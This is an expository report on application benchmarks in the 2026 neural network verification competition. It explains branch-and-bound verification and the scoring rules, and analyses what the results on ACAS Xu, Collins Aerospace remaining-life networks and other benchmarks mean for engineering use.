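# Application benchmarks in the neural network verification competition (VNN-COMP) and what they say about readiness for use

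## How the competition measures verification, and what readiness would mean

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) is a yearly contest between verifiers, which are programs that try to prove statements about neural networks. Each verifier receives a trained network, a statement about its behaviour and a time limit, and must either prove that the statement holds for every allowed input or find an input that violates it. Researchers in formal methods, the part of computer science concerned with proving hardware and software correct, held the first edition in 2020 and presented the results of the seventh in Lisbon in July 2026. Many of the test problems use small images that machine-learning researchers have long used to compare methods. Others come from engineering, including aircraft collision avoidance, the wear of aircraft parts, database indexes, power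 grids, controllers and road vision. Results on the engineering problems are some evidence of where proof could already support an engineering decision.

Testing alone cannot provide that support. An engineer can try a million small changes to one photograph without finding an error, and the next change may still cause one. In *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2019) quote Edsger Dijkstra's remark that "testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs". They attribute the limited use of neural networks in safety-critical settings to the networks' reputation as unpredictable black boxes.

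### What a verifier has to answer

A verification query consists of a network, a set of allowed inputs (the precondition) and a set of acceptable outputs (the postcondition). *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* (Brix, Müller and colleagues, 2023) defines the task as proving that every allowed input leads to an acceptable output, or else giving a counterexample. In the most familiar kind of query, the allowed inputs are all the images in which every pixel is within some small amount ε of its value in a given photograph, and an output is acceptable if it keeps the right label. This property is local, meaning that a proof covers only the images within ε of that photograph.

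By convention, the query file describes a counterexample to the property. UNSAT (unsatisfiable) therefore means that no counterexample exists and the property is proven, while SAT means that the verifier found one and the property is refuted.

Bunel and colleagues write all such queries in the same form. They add the property to the end of the network as extra layers, so that the network outputs a single number, which is positive wherever the property holds. The answer to the query then depends only on the minimum of this output over the allowed inputs. If the minimum is positive, the property holds by that margin. If it is negative, the input that produces it is a counterexample.

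### Bounds first, then branches

A very small network can illustrate how verifiers work. It has one input x between −1 and 1, and its output is the sum of two hidden neurons, ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). A ReLU (rectified linear unit) leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. The verifier must prove that the output never exceeds 1.5.

Bound propagation starts with the range of the input and computes a guaranteed range for each neuron, layer by layer. Both hidden neurons receive a number between −1 and 1, so each outputs a number between 0 and 1, and their sum lies between 0 and 2. The upper limit of 2 is sound, since no input can produce a larger sum, but it is above 1.5, so the query remains undecided. The calculation doesn't account for the two neurons never being on together, because the first needs a positive x and the second a negative one.

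The next step is to split the input range at x = 0. For x from 0 to 1, the first neuron outputs x and the second outputs 0, so the sum is at most 1. For x from −1 to 0, the first outputs 0 and the second outputs −x, so the sum is again at most 1. The two halves cover every allowed input, and the output stays below 1.5 in both, which proves the property. If the property were instead that the output never exceeds 0.9, the input x = 1 would be enough to refute it, because the output there is 1.

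This procedure is branch and bound. In *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022), the verifier is done with a piece of the problem if the lower bound on its margin is above 0. If it finds a concrete input with a margin below 0, it has refuted the property and ends the whole search. Otherwise, it splits the piece again.

In the example, splitting the input at 0 is the same as splitting on whether the first neuron is on or off. In larger networks the two kinds of split differ. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 input numbers, and halving the range of each one just once would produce 2^3072 pieces. Verifiers for image networks therefore usually split neurons, while splitting the input remains practical for networks with a handful of inputs. Only unstable neurons, whose computed range includes both positive and negative values, need to be split.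 The others are always on or always off in the region, so they behave linearly.

With n unstable neurons, there may be up to 2^n cases to check. Twenty give about a million, and a hundred give more than 10^30. A bound that settles a piece early removes every case beneath it, but the problem is NP-hard, and nobody knows a method that avoids exponential growth on all networks. Bunel and colleagues found that the difficulty also depends on ε, which makes sense because a wider input region widens the range of every neuron and leaves more of them unstable. The same network can therefore be easy to verify at a small ε and infeasible to verify at a large one.

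Better bounds reduce the number of splits. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) describes the usual improvement, linear relaxation, which encloses each unstable ReLU between straight lines instead of giving it a fixed range. On the small network, the upper lines are (x + 1)/2 for the first neuron and (1 − x)/2 for the second. They add up to 1 for every x, so the property follows without any splits.

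A verifier also has to use the splits when it computes bounds, and for some years this was the weak point of the fast methods. Suppose a verifier takes the first neuron as on but still lets x range from −1 to 1 when it bounds the second. It gets 2 again, so the split has not improved the bound in that half. Linear-programming solvers take such constraints into account but are slow and do not run well on graphics processors. In *Beta-CROWN*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) built the constraints into bound propagation through extra adjustable multipliers, and reported speeds up to a thousand times those of branch and bound with linear programming. The verifier that grew out of this work, α,β-CROWN, won the competition in 2021 and again in 2026.

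SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entry that Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University submitted in 2026, gives a rough measure of how much other techniques add to bound propagation. It runs a quick search for a counterexample, then tries bound propagation, and never branches. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that SuperSimple found 1,007 counterexamples in the main track against 1,182 for α,β-CROWN, but only 544 proofs against 1,982. Simple methods were therefore enough for most counterexamples but not for most proofs. The gap in proofs probably overstates the value of branching on ordinary problems, because some proposers had removed the instances that simple bounds can prove, and SuperSimple gave no answers on some benchmarks.

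Verification of this kind is exact, or complete, because it always ends in a proof or a counterexample if given enough time. Competition runs have a time limit, so they may end with neither.

### The rules in 2026

Each instance in the competition consists of one network, one property and one time limit, and a benchmark is a set of related instances. Networks come in ONNX, a common exchange format for trained models, and properties in VNN-LIB, a language made for stating them. The second version of VNN-LIB, which appeared in 2026, can express properties that involve several networks or several runs of one network.

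Whoever proposes a benchmark also sets its time limits, which under the rules may add up to no more than six hours. A benchmark could therefore have six instances of an hour each or a hundred of 3.6 minutes each. The totals can exceed six hours in practice. According to statistics from Ladner and colleagues, the limits add up to 15.0 hours for an aircraft-taxiing benchmark and 11.5 for a power-grid benchmark, but only 0.3 for one set of controller problems. Timeouts in different benchmarks are therefore not directly comparable, and a timeout is not evidence that the property is false.

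The organisers run every tool themselves on rented Amazon (AWS) machines that cost the same. Teams could choose a machine with 64 virtual processors and no graphics card, or one of two machines with fewer processors and a graphics card. Ten of the thirteen tools ran on the newer graphics machine and three on the one without a graphics card. The organisers measured how long each tool takes to start, which ranged from 0.9 to 10.9 seconds, and adjusted the time limits to account for it.

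A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points. A wrong answer loses 150, up from 100 in 2021 and 2022, and a timeout, a crash or an "unknown" earns nothing. There is no bonus for speed, although in 2021 the two fastest tools on each instance received extra points. Under these rules, a tool gains on average by submitting an uncertain answer if such answers are right more than 15 times in 16. The penalty is a sensible deterrent in a contest, but a certification authority would need a much stricter standard.

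For each benchmark, the organisers then divide every tool's points by the best tool's points and multiply by 100. A score of 100 therefore means that a tool did best that year, even if it left some instances unsolved. On the traffic-sign benchmark, α,β-CROWN scored 100 after solving 36 of 45 instances (80%). All 36 were refutations, and no tool proved any property. A score can also be lower than the solved rate. On SoundnessBench, a set of problems designed to catch faulty verifiers, α,β-CROWN answered 59 of 60 instances correctly (98.3%) and one incorrectly, which gave it 590 − 150 = 440 points. Vibecheck, a newer tool, earned 530 points with fewer correct answers and no wrong ones, so α,β-CROWN scored only 83.0. For questions about practical use, the solved rate together with the number of wrong answers is a better measure than the score.

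Since 2024 the competition has had two scored tracks. The regular track takes the benchmarks that at least half of the tool teams voted for, and the extended track takes the others that received at least one vote. In 2026 the regular track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances and the extended track had 6 with 245, for a total of 3,618 instances on 553 networks. The result tables list 13 tools, but the text of the report by Ladner and colleagues mentions eleven teams, probably because Stony Brook University and Vanderbilt University each entered two tools.

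Tool authors know the benchmarks in advance. The planned calendar in Wooding (2026), *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation*, set a deadline of 8 May for new benchmarks and 30 June for final tool scripts, more than seven weeks later. On the VNN-COMP website, the organisers ask proposers for a generator that draws new instances from a random seed, which keeps teams from preparing for individual instances. Teams may still tune their settings to each benchmark, and Brix and colleagues warn that performance can vary a great deal with those settings, which are hard to choose without detailed knowledge of the tool. An engineer who runs the same program on an unfamiliar network should expect somewhat worse results than those in the competition tables.

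### Where the thirty benchmarks come from

The table sorts the benchmarks by origin. An application benchmark uses networks or properties taken or adapted from a practical use, whether or not a company submitted the benchmark. Image-classification research benchmarks use the standard image datasets or close variants of them. Tool tests are problems that researchers built to examine the verifiers themselves.

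| Origin | Benchmark | Subject | Track | Instances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Application | ACAS Xu | Aircraft collision-avoidance advisories | Regular | 186 |
| Application | Isomorphic ACAS Xu | Variant of ACAS Xu | Extended | 50 |
| Application | Monotonic ACAS Xu | Variant of ACAS Xu | Extended | 50 |
| Application | Collins RUL CNN | Remaining life of aircraft equipment | Regular | 62 |
| Application | Collins Aerospace | Not described | Extended | 6 |
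| Application | NN4Sys | Database indexes, query estimates, video streaming | Regular | 194 |
| Application | MalBeWare | Malware classification | Regular | 150 |
| Application | ml4acopf | Power-grid operation | Regular | 69 |
| Application | Cersyve | Safety certificates for controllers | Regular | 12 |
| Application | LSNC-ReLU | Stability of a drone controller | Regular | 80 |
| Application | LinearizeNN | Aircraft taxiing | Regular | 60 |
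| Application | Adaptive cruise control | Car following | Extended | 50 |
| Application | Traffic signs recognition | Road-sign classification | Regular | 45 |
| Application | CCTSDB-YOLO | Road-sign detection | Extended | 39 |
| Application | YOLO | Object detection | Regular | 72 |
| Application | MetaRoom | Indoor robot vision under camera motion | Regular | 100 |
| Application | safeNLP | Sentence classification for chatbots | Regular | 1,080 |
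| Application | Smart Turn multimodal | Not described | Extended | 50 |
| Image-classification research | cGAN | Generated images of a vehicle ahead | Regular | 21 |
| Image-classification research | Challenging certified training | Small colour images | Regular | 60 |
| Image-classification research | CIFAR-100 | Small colour images | Regular | 200 |
| Image-classification research | TinyImageNet | Small colour images | Regular | 200 |
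| Image-classification research | CORA | Digits and small colour images | Regular | 180 |
| Image-classification research | Dist Shift | Sheared handwritten digits | Regular | 72 |
| Image-classification research | VGGNet16 | Large photographs | Regular | 18 |
| Image-classification research | ViT | Small colour images, transformer networks | Regular | 200 |
| Tool test | ReluSplitter | Older problems made harder | Regular | 120 |
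| Tool test | SAT ReLU | Logic puzzles written as networks | Regular | 100 |
| Tool test | SoundnessBench | Hidden counterexamples | Regular | 60 |
| Tool test | TLL Verify Bench | Networks of a special lattice form | Regular | 32 |

Some of these placements are debatable. cGAN generates images of a road scene, but its proposers built it to study generative networks themselves. YOLO is a smaller version of a general-purpose detector and isn't tied to a particular product. Ladner and colleagues had no descriptions from the proposers of MalBeWare and the six extended benchmarks, so those rows are based on the benchmarks' names and, for MalBeWare, a two-word entry in an overview table. Smart Turn's row is the least certain of these.

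By this count, 18 benchmarks and 2,355 instances come from applications. Nearly half of those instances belong to safeNLP, so a solved rate pooled over all of them would largely reflect results on one small sentence classifier. The competition score, by contrast, gives Cersyve, with 12 instances, the same weight as safeNLP, with 1,080. The benchmarks therefore have to be assessed individually.

### Readiness

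Readiness here means how far an engineer can rely on a method for a stated purpose, as opposed to how well the method does on test problems. The same tool may be ready for one purpose and far from ready for another. A team that wants to find faults before release needs counterexamples, and can tolerate a verifier that leaves half the cases undecided. A team that wants to show an aviation authority that a fault cannot occur needs correct proofs that cover the conditions in which the equipment will operate.

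Engineers often express maturity in technology readiness levels, a scale that NASA began in the 1970s and that now has nine steps. Level 1 means that someone has observed the basic principle, level 4 that a component works in the laboratory, level 6 that a prototype has been demonstrated in a relevant environment, level 7 that a prototype has been demonstrated in the operational environment, and level 9 that the system has been proven in service. A solved competition instance looks most like level 4, since a component has worked on a prepared problem under controlled conditions. However, the network and the method for verifying it need separate ratings, because the network may have been in service for years while the method has only been used in the laboratory. A single level also doesn't suit a verifier that handles a network with five inputs in seconds but fails on one that takes camera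 images. The levels are a useful vocabulary, but no rule converts a solved rate into one of them.

Three questions bring out what a competition result is worth for a given use, and safeNLP is a convenient first case for them.

The safeNLP benchmark starts from the requirement that a chatbot should recognise when a user asks whether it is human, or asks for medical advice, however the question is worded. A verifier cannot work on wording directly, so the proposers generated altered versions of each sentence, used a separate language model to turn them all into lists of 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box that contains the results. The property to verify is that a classifier with one hidden layer of 128 neurons assigns every point in the box to the right class.

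α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each solved all 1,080 instances within the limit of 20 seconds per instance. They proved the desired property in 418 instances and refuted it in 662, so the classifier lacks the property in 61% of the cases. Reporting only the 100% solve rate would omit this more important result.

The proof does not cover the language model that turns sentences into numbers for the system in use, so a new paraphrase may fall outside the box, where nothing is guaranteed. A counterexample is a point in the box, and it may not correspond to any sentence.

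## ACAS Xu: aircraft collision-avoidance advisories

ACAS Xu recommends turns to unmanned aircraft to help them avoid collisions. It is a version of ACAS X, the intended successor to TCAS, the collision-avoidance system that large commercial aircraft must carry. ACAS X should prevent more collisions than TCAS with fewer needless alerts. In 2017, three years before the first competition, researchers began testing verifiers on neural networks from the development of ACAS Xu, which allows a comparison of solve times over nine years.

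*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) explains that neural networks were attractive for ACAS Xu because they use less memory. Development had centred on a lookup table that maps sensor measurements to advisories. The table needed more than 2 GB of memory, which was a concern for certified avionics hardware. The 45 small networks that replace it together need less than 3 MB.

The replacement also creates a new problem for certification, because a network accepts any combination of numbers within its input ranges, while a table has a finite number of entries. Earlier certification work included tests on 1.5 million simulated encounters, and Katz and colleagues argue that such tests cannot show that a network never produces a wrong advisory between the tested points.

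### The networks and the ten properties

Seven quantities describe a situation: the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The developers limited the time to nine fixed values and trained a separate network for each combination of time and previous advisory. There are five possible advisories, so this gave 45 networks. Each network takes the other five quantities as inputs and has six hidden layers with 300 ReLU neurons in total.

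The five outputs are scores, one for each advisory, and the system chooses the advisory with the lowest score. "Clear of conflict" means the aircraft can keep its course. The other four advisories are weak (1.5 degrees per second) and strong (3.0 degrees per second) turns to the left or right.

Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks. Property 1 requires the score for "clear of conflict" to stay below a fixed threshold when the intruder is far away and much slower than the aircraft carrying the system. Property 3 forbids a network from advising "clear of conflict" in certain situations with the intruder directly ahead. Property 7 forbids a strong turn when the vertical separation is large.

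Property 3 restricts the advisory itself, whereas Property 1 only limits one score. A network could satisfy Property 1 and still advise a turn if the score for turning were even lower.

The competition applies properties 1 to 4 to all 45 networks and properties 5 to 10 to one network each, which makes 180 + 6 = 186 instances. At 116 seconds each, they just fit into the six-hour limit per benchmark.

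### Why five inputs make the problem easier

Most of the properties cover a large region of possible encounters instead of a small neighbourhood of one data point. A single pass of bound propagation over such a region usually gives bounds that are too loose, so the verifier has to split the problem. Because the networks have only five inputs, it can split the input ranges themselves. Cutting each range into ten parts gives 100,000 boxes, and a graphics processor can bound many boxes at once. In practice a verifier needs far fewer, because it splits further only where the bounds are still inconclusive.

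Halving the range of one input, such as the intruder's distance, can also narrow the ranges of all 300 ReLU neurons, so many become stable without being split themselves, whereas splitting one neuron fixes the state of that neuron and may help with some others.

SuperSimple, one of the weaker entries in 2026, never branches, and it proved 54 of the 139 instances in which the property holds. Agate, an early prototype by David Shriver and also among the weaker entries, uses cruder interval bounds but splits the inputs, and it proved 85. The comparison isn't clean, since Agate ran on a graphics card and SuperSimple didn't, but it suggests that on networks of this kind, crude bounds on many small boxes can prove more than one careful bound on the whole region. SuperSimple proved none of the 45 instances of property 1, which, as worded, doesn't restrict the intruder's position or heading. Its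 proofs came from situations with the intruder directly ahead, where the region is narrower.

### From ten days to five minutes

Before 2017, verifiers made for neural networks could handle a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons. Reluplex, a program by Katz and colleagues, extends the simplex algorithm, a standard method for solving systems of linear constraints. It represents each ReLU by two variables, one for its input and one for its output, and lets their values temporarily violate the ReLU function. It then repairs the violations one at a time, and considers a neuron's on and off cases separately only after repairing the same pair five times. Splitting about 10% of the neurons this way was often enough to settle the rest.

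General-purpose solvers did badly on the same networks. In a trial of eight simple queries with a four-hour limit, CVC4 and Z3 solved none, Yices and MathSat solved two each, and the commercial optimiser Gurobi solved three. Reluplex solved all eight, taking 93 seconds on the slowest.

The ten real properties took much longer. Reluplex solved 166 of 171 cases, and the times for those add up to just over ten days. Its times in the table are averages over the networks it solved. The 2026 results are from the run times Ladner and colleagues list for PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List and one of the three tools that solved every instance. They number the instances without naming the properties, but the order evidently follows the properties, since the pattern of proofs and refutations matches the one from 2017.

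| Property | Reluplex, 2017 | Time per solved network | PyRAT, 2026 | Time per network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 proven, 4 unfinished | 2.7 hours | 45 proven | 1 to 3 seconds |
| 2 | 1 proven, 35 refuted | 38 minutes | 6 proven, 39 refuted | 0.5 to 25 seconds |
| 3 | 42 proven | 11 minutes | 42 proven, 3 refuted | 0.5 to 3 seconds |
| 4 | 42 proven | 5 minutes | 42 proven, 3 refuted | about 1 second |
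| 5 | Proven | 5.4 hours | Proven | 3.2 seconds |
| 6 | Proven | 50 hours | Proven | 10.3 seconds |
| 7 | Unfinished | – | Refuted | 1.8 seconds |
| 8 | Refuted | 11 hours | Refuted | 1.4 seconds |
| 9 | Proven | 28 hours | Proven | 2.1 seconds |
| 10 | Proven | 5.5 hours | Proven | 1.6 seconds |

PyRAT's times for all 186 instances add up to about five minutes, excluding startup, which the organisers measured at 7.5 seconds per run. Reluplex had failed to resolve property 7, but α,β-CROWN showed that it is false by finding a counterexample in 0.37 seconds.

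Part of this gain comes from hardware. Reluplex was a proof of concept built on an open-source linear-programming solver, while most of the 2026 tools had a graphics card with 24 GB of memory. But nnenum, a verifier from Stony Brook University, solved 183 instances without a graphics card, usually within seconds, although it also gave one wrong answer. Better algorithms must therefore account for a good share of the improvement.

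Comparisons between consecutive years have the same problem. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), PyRAT ran without a graphics card in 2025 and moved to a machine with one in 2026. The software changes every year too. In 2025 the α,β-CROWN team added a technique that discards the parts of a region already proven and tightens the bounds on the rest, for input splits as well as neuron splits. A faster time in a later edition could come from either the hardware or the software.

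### The 2026 results

Vibecheck, PyRAT and α,β-CROWN each solved 186 instances, proving 139 and refuting 47. Most of their proofs took 1 to 5 seconds, and α,β-CROWN found every counterexample in about half a second or less. CORA solved 184 instances and NeuralSAT 183.

Instance 65, from property 2, was the slowest for most of these tools. α,β-CROWN proved it in 12.9 seconds, PyRAT in 13.1, Vibecheck in 18.1, NeuralSAT in 43.0 and nnenum in 67.0. The other eight tools gave no answer. Instance 73, also from property 2, took α,β-CROWN 3.9 seconds but PyRAT 25.4, so the difficulty depends partly on the tool. All five times on instance 65 are well within the 116-second limit, and this benchmark no longer separates the best verifiers.

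The networks and properties have been public since 2017, so years of tuning may have made these results better than the tools would achieve on new networks. NeuralSAT provides a partial check, because its developers say it runs on all benchmarks without tuning. It proved all 139 true properties and missed only three counterexamples, though its proofs typically took 11 to 14 seconds. Tuning may explain some of the leading tools' speed, but an engineer with a similar network could probably expect answers without it.

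### Properties that relate two runs or two networks

Two more benchmarks, monotonic ACAS Xu and isomorphic ACAS Xu, appeared in 2026. Each has 50 instances, with about 100 seconds per instance. Ladner and colleagues do not define either. The monotonic one seems to relate two runs of the same network and the isomorphic one to compare two networks, judging by their names and by the new version of the property language, which both require.

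A monotonicity property might be that the score for "clear of conflict" never gets worse as the intruder's distance grows and everything else stays the same. Because a violation involves two runs of the network, the verifier has to consider two inputs at once and bound the difference between their outputs.

Separate bounds do not work well for this. If a score lies between 0 and 10 in both runs, subtracting the ranges gives a difference between −10 and 10, even if the two inputs are identical and the true difference is 0. A useful bound has to account for how the two runs depend on each other. PyRAT's developers say they handled the new relations between inputs and between networks with the tool's "relational zonotopic domains", a way of representing sets of values.

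On the monotonic benchmark, four tools refuted all 50 instances and CORA refuted 47. No tool proved any instance, so the result shows that the tools can find counterexamples to such properties, but not whether they can prove them. What the result means for the networks is also unclear, because a tiny dip in a score is enough to refute monotonicity and need not change the advisory. The original lookup table may not have been monotonic either.

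The isomorphic benchmark is more informative about proofs. α,β-CROWN solved all 50 instances, proving 46 and refuting 4. PyRAT proved 40 and refuted none, Vibecheck solved 38, and CORA solved 32. PyRAT and Vibecheck had solved every ordinary ACAS Xu instance, but with two networks instead of one, they left 10 and 12 instances undecided.

This kind of query could help a team that has examined one network thoroughly and then retrains or compresses it. The team would want to know that the new version stays close to the old one. Whether the 46 proofs would help with that depends on how large a difference the properties allow.

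### What the answers mean for an aircraft

Most of the 47 refutations probably do not point to faults. Property 2, which accounts for 39 of them, requires that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring advisory when the intruder is distant and slow. Katz and colleagues found it false on 35 networks and later judged the behaviour acceptable, because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory. If the aircraft is already turning, the network may advise continuing the turn.

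Six more refutations come from properties 3 and 4, which both forbid the advisory "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead. The original definitions covered only 42 of the 45 networks, but the competition uses all 45. For each property, the 2026 tools proved 42 instances and refuted three, so the refuted instances very likely involve the three networks that the original definitions left out. Judging by their position in the list, these could be the networks for the longest times until loss of vertical separation, where keeping course can be the right advice.

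The remaining properties, 7 and 8, each cover one network. A network violates property 7 if it advises a strong turn despite a large vertical separation. Property 8 requires a network that last advised a weak left turn to continue it or give the all-clear when vertical separation is large. Both failures involve unnecessary or inconsistent turns rather than missed warnings. They would still matter to a developer, and the verifier is useful here because it produces an input that the developer can examine.

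The results are also limited to the benchmark's networks, which Katz and colleagues describe as an early prototype. Neither they nor Ladner and colleagues identify these networks with any system in service. A proof holds only for the exact weights in the file, so it would not carry over to other networks, even ones with the same inputs and training data. This is a modest obstacle for networks of this size, because the developers could rerun all the queries in a few minutes. They would need access to the weights and would have to check that the avionics computes the same function as the file.

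The properties leave out most of what happens in an encounter. Each query concerns one network at one moment. In flight, each advisory changes the aircraft's course and therefore the next inputs, and the previous advisory and the remaining time determine which of the 45 networks runs next. None of the ten properties requires that an aircraft following the advisories throughout an encounter avoid the intruder. The properties also do not cover sensor errors, a delayed response to an advisory or a second intruder.

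A proof about a whole encounter would need a model of how both aircraft move, and the verifier would have to track their possible positions through many successive advisories. CORA's developers call this closed-loop verification, as opposed to the competition's open-loop queries. The uncertainty would tend to grow with each step, so a time of a few seconds per query gives little idea of how much computation an entire encounter would need.

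The 1.5 million simulated encounters followed complete flights but tested only a finite number of them, whereas the proofs cover every input in a region but only for a single decision. An engineer could reasonably use the verifiers now to search for bad advisories and to guarantee particular rules, such as never giving the all-clear in a defined head-on situation, while relying on other evidence that the aircraft stay apart.

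## Collins Aerospace's predictor of remaining equipment life

In 2022 Collins Aerospace, a large American supplier of aircraft systems, submitted a problem to the competition itself, whereas ACAS Xu had arrived through academic research. The problem consists of three neural networks that estimate how much longer a piece of aircraft equipment will last, and properties the networks should satisfy. To use a neural network in a safety-critical function, a company has to convince a certification authority that the network does nothing unintended. According to *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022), Collins wanted to give verification researchers a realistic case of this kind and bring them closer to the aerospace industry.

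### Maintenance based on condition

Remaining useful life is how long a component, such as a bearing, hydraulic pump or engine, can keep running before it needs repair or replacement. In condition-based maintenance, sensors monitor a part and mechanics service it when its present or predicted condition calls for it, rather than at fixed intervals as in preventive maintenance. Collins expects condition-based maintenance to remove or postpone some inspections, improve the timing of jobs such as replacing lubricant, and save a good deal of money.

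The company also mentions giving the estimate to pilots during flight. This use would need much stronger evidence, because a pilot has little time and few ways to check a surprising estimate, while a maintenance planner can compare it with other records or send someone to look at the part.

### The networks and their properties

Each network receives a window of sensor data, which contains measurements from a set of sensors at several successive time steps. For example, 20 measurements at each of 20 time steps would give 400 inputs. The network outputs one number, the estimated remaining life.

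The three networks are convolutional. A convolutional layer applies the same small set of weights, called a filter, at successive positions in its input, so it can respond to a pattern such as rising vibration wherever it occurs in the window. The result at each position is a weighted sum, and the only other operation is the ReLU, so exact verifiers can handle these networks with the same methods they use for ACAS Xu. The networks differ in the number of filters and the size of the window. They have between 60,000 and 262,000 parameters and between 400 and 800 inputs, while an ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 parameters and five inputs. Collins trained all three on the same recordings of a mechanical component wearing out in flight.

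Collins proposed three kinds of property:

- A robustness property takes one window from the test data, lets 2 to 16 of its inputs change by 5 to 40%, and limits how far the estimate may move.
- A monotonicity property also starts from one recorded window. It shifts inputs in one direction by 5 to 20% and requires the estimate to respond in the expected direction. If a reading that rises with wear goes up, for instance, the estimated life should not go up too.
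- An "if-then" property gives a range for the inputs and requires the estimate to fall within an expected range. It need not centre on a recorded window, and Collins varied the width of the ranges to make some of these properties harder than others.

The monotonicity properties are weaker than their name suggests. The 2022 property format could not describe two runs of one network, so the verifier compares the estimate for each shifted window with a fixed number, the estimate for the original window. Suppose the estimate is 100 hours for the original window, 80 when a vibration reading rises by 10%, and 95 when it rises by 20%. The property holds because no estimate exceeds 100, yet between 10% and 20% the estimated remaining life increases as the vibration gets worse. Ruling this out would take a query about two runs, like those that seem to make up the monotonic ACAS Xu benchmark.

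### A robustness property as a query

This example uses invented numbers, but its query has the same form as those in the benchmark. A network with 400 inputs estimates from a recorded window of readings that 100 flight hours remain. The developer wants to know whether errors of up to 10% in four of the readings could change the estimate by 10 hours or more.

The query file gives a lower and an upper limit for each input. The limits are equal for 396 inputs, which fixes them at their recorded values. The other four may vary by 10% in either direction. The file defines a counterexample as any window within these limits whose estimate is at most 90 or at least 110.

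Let d1 to d4 be the relative changes in the four readings, each between −0.1 and 0.1. Bound propagation with linear relaxation might find that the estimate is always at least

99 − 20·d1 − 10·d2 + 15·d3 − 5·d4.

This expression is smallest when every change lowers it, which gives 99 − 0.1 × (20 + 10 + 15 + 5) = 94. If the same calculation gives an upper limit of 107, the estimate stays between 94 and 107, no counterexample exists, and the verifier returns UNSAT without splitting anything.

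If the changes can reach 40%, the same expression falls to 99 − 0.4 × 50 = 79. In practice the lower bound would be even lower, because the wider region also makes the relaxation looser. A lower bound of 79 neither proves nor refutes the property, so the verifier would have to split the problem or find an actual window with an estimate of 90 or less.

### Results in 2026

Seven tools solved all 62 instances in 2026, each proving 45 properties and refuting 17. The table gives their run times, excluding startup, from the instance list in the report by Ladner and colleagues.

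| Tool | Graphics card | Time per proof | Time per counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | Yes | about 1 second | 0.3 to 0.4 seconds |
| Vibecheck | Yes | about 0.9 seconds | about 1.1 seconds |
| PyRAT | Yes | 0.2 to 1.3 seconds | about 0.1 seconds |
| nnenum | No | 0.1 to 2.5 seconds | 0.1 to 2.2 seconds |
| N2v | Yes | 1 to 2 seconds | 0.1 to 0.3 seconds |
| NeuralSAT | Yes | 4 to 11 seconds | 0.2 to 0.5 seconds |
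| NNV | Yes | 8 to 13 seconds | 5 to 6 seconds |

The six-hour rule allows an average of 348 seconds per instance, and the slowest answer from any of these tools took 12.9 seconds. α,β-CROWN needed about 50 seconds for the whole benchmark, not counting the about six minutes it spent starting up once for each of the 62 instances.

These networks are five to twenty times larger than the ACAS Xu networks, but most tools verified them faster. The size of the allowed input region explains this better than the size of the network. An ACAS Xu property usually covers a wide range of encounters, whereas a robustness property here fixes at least 96% of the inputs. Few neurons can then change state, so the first set of bounds is often tight enough without branching. The run times fit this explanation. α,β-CROWN's proofs all took about a second, whereas run times usually vary widely between instances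 when a verifier has to branch, as α,β-CROWN's did on ACAS Xu.

Instance 58 is an exception. CORA took 20.1 seconds to prove it, compared with about 0.4 for nearly all the others, and PyRAT, nnenum and N2v also took longer than usual. SobolBox, one of the weaker entries, proved no other instance in this benchmark. It needed 994 seconds, so the time limit for instance 58 must have been far above the average. SobolBox's other 203 proofs in the regular track all came from benchmarks whose networks have two to five inputs. Instance 58 therefore probably lets only a few inputs vary, but over a wide range. An if-then property could have this form, though Ladner and colleagues do not say which instances test which kind of property.

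On this benchmark, CORA proved all 45 true properties but found none of the 17 counterexamples, while SobolBox found every counterexample but proved only one property. A developer who needs both proofs and counterexamples could not rely on either tool alone. CORA's failure to find counterexamples is surprising because it found all 47 on ACAS Xu, and its settings for this benchmark may be the cause.

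The organisers still label the benchmark with the year 2022, and the description of the networks has not changed since then. The benchmark fairly represented what one company wanted to verify at the time, but it is too easy to show how much further the tools could go on the same networks. Real sensor noise affects every reading in a window at once, so a natural next step would be to let all 400 or 800 inputs vary by 1 or 2%. That query would probably be much harder, and more relevant to an engineer than a 40% change in a handful of readings.

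### What a refuted property means for a maintenance planner

The tools refuted 17 of the 62 properties, or 27%. How serious this is depends on the kind of property and the direction of the error. If the estimate is too high, the part stays on the aircraft too long and may fail in service. If it is too low, mechanics replace the part too early. An airline would accept many underestimates to avoid one overestimate.

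A refuted robustness property may not indicate a fault in the network. If vibration readings rise by 40%, the bearing may be failing, and the estimate should drop. The proposers' script chose the windows at random and varied the size of the change, so some of the properties may require the estimate to stay steady when it should change. A refuted monotonicity property is stronger evidence of a fault, provided that the shifted readings do indicate wear, because it means that some worse set of readings produces a longer estimated life.

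The counterexample is the most useful output, because a planner or developer can check whether it is physically plausible. A loose connector or electrical interference could change a few readings, in which case the developer could filter the signal, add a check for implausible jumps, or retrain the network. If no sensor could produce the combination of readings, the developer might narrow the allowed region and run the query again, which takes about a second.

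A proof is also useful for scheduling maintenance. If errors in certain readings can't move the estimate by more than 10 hours, the planner can allow 10 hours for them. This allowance doesn't include the network's ordinary prediction error, which may be much larger. A network that returned 100 hours for every input would satisfy all the robustness properties, and also the monotonicity properties if they allow the estimate to stay the same. It would fail the if-then properties if they required different estimates for healthy and worn parts. Otherwise, only a comparison with the actual lives of components would reveal the problem.

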